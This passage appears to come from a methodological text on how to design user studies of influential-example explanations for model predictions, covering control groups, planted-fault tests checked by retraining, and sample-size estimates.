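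None of the trials in the last row tested whether people could predict the model's outputs, or whether they accepted the right ones and rejected the wrong ones. In their 2023 survey, Poché and colleagues called for user studies of influential examples, because these are harder to interpret than examples similar to the input and their effect on trust was unclear. A year later, Nguyen and colleagues still found few studies of attribution that focused on users.

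A sound trial would show several groups of people the same predictions and vary only the training examples shown with them. One group would see the most influential examples, another the nearest neighbours, a third random examples with the predicted label, and a fourth no examples. The random group is essential because any plausible examples may make people look longer or feel more confident. If influential examples do no better than random ones, choosing them by influence has not contributed to the result.

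Studies of fault-finding should compare influential examples mainly with examples ranked by loss, rather than with random ones. Researchers could plant a fault, confirm by retraining that the influential examples affect the model's outputs, and then record how many people find the fault and how long they take. Without the retraining check, a poor result could come from inaccurate influence scores rather than from people's difficulty in using them.

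A study also needs more people when the effect is smaller. If examples raise the share of correct decisions from 60% to 70% and each person makes one decision, a trial needs about 350 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Asking each person for many decisions lowers that number, though by less if people differ a lot in skill. The cases should include enough wrong outputs to measure separately how often people follow them, because if the model is right 95% of the time, a person sees on average only one error in 20 cases.
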